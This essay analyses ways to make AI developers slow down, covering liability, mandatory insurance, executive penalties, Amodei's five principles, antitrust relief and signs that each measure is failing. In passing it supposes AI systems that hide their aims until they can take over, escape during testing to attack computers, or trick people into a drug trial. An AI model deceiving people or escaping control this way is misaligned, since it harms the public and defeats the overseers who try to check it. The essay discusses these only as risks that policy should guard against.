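|---|---|
| Whoever builds it first will rule the world | Nobody knows how to make it obey whoever builds it |
| We need a Manhattan Project for safe AI | We need a way to check that every large project has stopped |
| China could get there first | A system that escapes in China would threaten us, and the reverse |
| Only careful people should build it | Careful people can misjudge this too, so no one should decide alone |

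These suggestions are based on the calculation and the two cases, not on experiments. What the speaker says also has to be true. Someone who thinks that careful builders can probably control superintelligence shouldn't claim otherwise, and will find it harder to separate the danger from the prize. Talking about the power of superintelligence is less risky with the head of an AI lab, who already believes in it. Speakers need to take the most care with generals and ministers who have never thought about superintelligence.

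A persuader can probably get a first meeting without mentioning the AI race. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, state legislators' offices responded just as well to emails about ethics as to emails about technological competition. Campaigners may still be tempted to mention the race because it gets attention in Washington. The researcher Samm Sacks, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, says that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

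### Whether selfish reasons weaken moral ones

An appeal to self-interest might also damage a better motive. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa. Six of them introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have decided they were now paying for the service.

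An appeal to self-interest could also make a company head who has been asking what risk is acceptable for humanity less careful. Someone who thinks only of their own lifespan has reason to accept a higher risk than someone who wants humanity to survive.

Still, fining parents is different from presenting an argument to a decision-maker. The fine let parents make up for being late with a small payment, but no payment can make up for human extinction. Parents may also have taken the small fine as a sign that lateness wasn't very serious, and a large one might have worked. A study of ten day-care centers in one city can't show how powerful people respond to a threat to their lives.

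A 2013 experiment by the psychologist Laurel Evans and colleagues is more relevant here because it used arguments instead of fines. People who read environmental reasons for sharing car journeys later recycled more of their waste paper. Those who read about saving money did not, and neither did those who read both kinds of reason. Recycling paper is a small matter, but the result is a reason to find out what someone cares about before telling them that they could die. If a company head already talks about what they owe other people, the persuader can start there and mention the risk to the company head's own life only if they begin to make excuses.

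## Changing what decision-makers stand to lose

A company head who doubts that AI will kill them still cares about money, status and staying out of prison. Lawmakers can threaten all three, which gives the company head a reason to be careful even if they aren't persuaded by arguments about extinction. Lawmakers can also change the rules so that a company that slows down doesn't lose its lead to a rival.

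### Why lawsuits can't cover the worst cases

Suppose a company's next system has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But a company can pay no more in damages than it is worth. If it is worth $1.75 trillion, its owners' expected loss is 1% of that, or $17.5 billion, so a $20 billion precaution would cost them more than it saved. The same would be true if the possible harm were $20 trillion. If everyone died, the company would pay no damages at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

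Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it might do. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that when Texas made oil and gas producers insure against environmental damage, small producers pumped less oil and polluted less.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make companies pay for near misses. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks people into taking part, causing 100 of them $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim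 would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

American courts would resist this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules. He also thinks juries would at least know more than a regulator does beforehand, because they would have seen how the system failed.

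A harder problem is that the method needs near misses. Suppose only one in ten systems as dangerous as this one causes an accident that reaches court. The company then expects to pay a tenth of the $2 billion, and the award would have to be $20 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. A system that hid its aims until it could take over might cause no near misses, and Weil accepts that liability works badly in that case. Liability also can't reach a company whose published research helps a rival catch up and so pushes a third company into cutting corners.

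Weil wants strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under the usual negligence rule, a company can avoid liability by following the industry's normal practice, but the industry does not yet have a practice that would control a superintelligence.

### Insurance

An insurer charges for a disaster before it happens. It also has money of its own at stake, so it may inspect its clients and refuse the careless ones. But insurance can make clients less careful too, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, looks at when the inspections outweigh the carelessness. He finds that insurers do the most good under these conditions:

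- Accidents are rare, severe and mainly hurt outsiders. Customers already punish companies whose products hurt them, so insurers add less there.
- The insurer specializes in one industry, and preferably its clients own it.
- It has few competitors, so it keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for.
- Liability is clear and strict. Otherwise an insurer may save more by helping clients hide evidence than by preventing accidents.
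- Insurers have at least thought of the danger. They priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks caught them out.

Frontier AI fits the first condition well. An AI system that escaped during testing and attacked strangers' computers would be this kind of accident. The other conditions are mostly unmet. There is hardly any case law or accident data, and ordinary insurance policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

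Trout thinks lawmakers could create the missing conditions by requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6% to 10% of that sum, but would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore have to push AI companies to set up a jointly owned insurer, or force existing insurers to share the risk. A rule that required only $100 million of cover and let companies buy it from their own subsidiaries could achieve very little, because the largest companies would insure themselves and carry on as before.

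The price of insurance would not slow anyone down. At an annual premium of 10%, a $2 billion policy costs $200 million, about 0.01% of the value of a $1.75 trillion company. No company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage, which is 0.2% of the harm in the $10 trillion example. Trout himself doubts that Altman or Musk would behave differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. An inspector might change their behavior if he could withdraw a policy they legally need and gained nothing if they won the race. Stockton Rush fired an employee who could refuse him, but he could not have fired an insurer that the law required him to satisfy.

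Extinction itself is uninsurable, as Trout says, and he hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also make it less likely. (He works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.)

### Putting executives' own money and freedom at risk

When a company breaks a safety law, its shareholders usually pay the fine. California's SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is like a fine of about six cents for someone with $100,000. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which can mean prison, but its author removed that requirement before the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. China's Cybersecurity Law goes a little further. Since January 2026, it has allowed fines of up to 1 million yuan (about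 $140,000) on individuals responsible for the most serious security failures.

Britain has tried holding bankers personally responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each bank must name the person responsible for each important part of its business. Regulators can fine or ban that person if something goes wrong there and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision makes a bank collapse can go to prison for up to seven years.

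The evidence that this works is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated its own rules in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behavior, but firms have good reason to tell their regulator that. Penalties for individuals have been rare and small. After a botched computer upgrade locked TSB's customers out of their accounts in 2018, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its chief information officer £81,620.

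A historical study gives stronger evidence because it compares bankers who had more to lose with bankers who had less. In 19th-century New England, new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the change risked less of the household's wealth. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks run by these men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

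Companies can also delay executives' pay, so that a disaster wipes out money they haven't received yet. James Cayne of Bear Stearns lost most of a fortune in shares, but *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, found that the bank's top five executives had collected about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. After the financial crisis, Britain made banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for seven years. It cut this to four years in 2025, so such rules may be weakened as people forget the disaster that prompted them.

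The form of pay matters as well as the delay. Suppose a company owes an executive $100 million in shares. Racing would raise their value by 20% if it succeeded, but carries a 10% chance of an accident that bankrupts the company. Racing would make the shares worth $108 million on average, so the executive races. If the company owed the same $100 million in bonds, which don't gain value from a successful race, racing would reduce their value to $90 million on average and the executive would hold back.

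A fine would hardly trouble Musk, but a ban from running an AI company might, because it would take away rank and power, which seem to drive many AI executives more than money does. Any penalty also has to apply before a catastrophe, while courts can still enforce it. For example, a law could punish executives for skipping a required test or lying about the result.

### Amodei's five principles

None of these penalties helps a company that would like to slow down but expects a rival to overtake it. On November 30 Amodei proposed rules for every frontier company at once. As Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he argued that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. He wants American law to include these five things:

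1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
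3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to host them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company can't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. But he thinks liability alone is not enough, and he would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, the standard Weil considers too weak.

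Mowshowitz agrees that states should stay free to act and that liability is vital but not enough by itself. His main complaint is that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful operation can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company could follow all five principles and its AI could still kill the people who run the company.

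**Embedded evaluators** make the other limits believable, because rivals can't see each other's hidden progress. The evaluators could report how much computing power goes into training and research without revealing what the models can do. They will struggle if development gets much faster. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027, and that even evaluators inside a lab may not be able to tell whether development is safe once AI systems rapidly build their own successors.

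**Incident reporting** could help persuade company heads that the danger is real, since accidents seem to move them more than arguments do. But it conflicts with Weil's punitive damages, because a company that might owe $2 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA. An AI law could similarly reduce damages for companies that report near misses at once, and punish concealment much more heavily.

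The speed limit would have a modest effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

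By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next AI model puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimates for the legal wait assume that it applies to every small improvement. But Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

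Lifland supports the first three principles but prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Leicht considers limits on computing power fairly easy to game. A company could record research as product work, and an evaluator would have to know the business well to object.

### Letting rivals agree to slow down

American companies can't safely agree among themselves to slow AI development. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and individuals who break it can get up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear cartel behavior such as price-fixing, but an agreement to hold back better products looks similar. The head of an AI lab therefore faces at least a theoretical risk of prison for agreeing to slow down, and no comparable risk for racing.

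A good motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers argued to the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. The judges had some reason to be suspicious, since in 1969 the government had accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. Rival AI labs that met to discuss their pace could likewise agree to delay an expensive safeguard.

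If Congress set the speed limit itself, the companies would not need an agreement. Passing such a law would take time, and Donald Trump might veto it. A narrower law could exempt agreements made with a government official present from antitrust law, as long as they covered training speed and safety tests and not prices. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but a customer could still sue.

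### How to tell if a measure is failing

Each of these measures addresses a different weakness in the argument from self-interest, but a company could formally comply with any of them without becoming safer.

| Measure | What it makes more likely to be true | How it could fail | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | The company loses more from danger than it gains from speed | Companies prevent or hide small accidents and leave the large risk alone | Lawsuits become rare while evaluators keep finding the same faults |
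| Required insurance | The same, and an outsider can refuse a launch | Insurers compete for clients by asking for less | Careless labs pay the same as careful ones, and nobody loses cover |
| Penalties and deferred pay for executives | The person in charge loses more from danger than they gain from speed | Executives avoid written warnings or pass the duty down | Regulators fine junior managers and never the chief executive |
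| Incident reporting | Decision-makers believe the danger is real | Companies report only trivial incidents | Journalists learn of the serious ones first |
| Embedded evaluators | One company's restraint lowers the danger, because rivals can see it and respond | Evaluators depend on the lab for money and access | Their reports never delay anything |
| Speed limit | Restraint lowers the danger, because rivals slow down too | Companies split large advances into small ones | Few models trigger a wait, but capabilities grow as fast as before |
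| Relief from competition law | Company heads have the power to act on their fear | They use it to protect profits | Prices rise, or the agreed limit is too loose to affect anyone |

### The case against

Critics worry that the leading companies will write these rules to suit themselves, and Anthropic's own lobbying is some evidence for this. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had quietly shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Labs could have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and the bill would have overridden some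 state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Amodei's November principles are stronger than the draft because they drop the word "imminent" and let the government block training as well as release. The next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists give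 Congress will show whether the company supports those principles.

Slowing AI also delays cures. Roughly 10 million people die worldwide every two months. Even if superintelligence would end all death on arrival, a two-month delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.12 percentage points. This is a good argument for a short delay but not for indefinite restrictions. Weil blames American safety rules for almost entirely stifling nuclear power, which turned out to be about as safe as wind and solar. A speed limit that expires unless Congress renews it would reduce the risk of stifling AI in the same way.

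Finally, rules in one country can help companies in another. A developer could also move its training abroad, where American courts and inspectors have less reach. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports to China and on Chinese use of data centers elsewhere. That may be enough for the speed limit he proposes. By Lifland's figures, a 60- to 90-day wait sets a developer back by at most about five months, which is less than the six to twelve months by which Amodei thinks democracies lead China. But Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and no American law can provide those years unless China slows down too.
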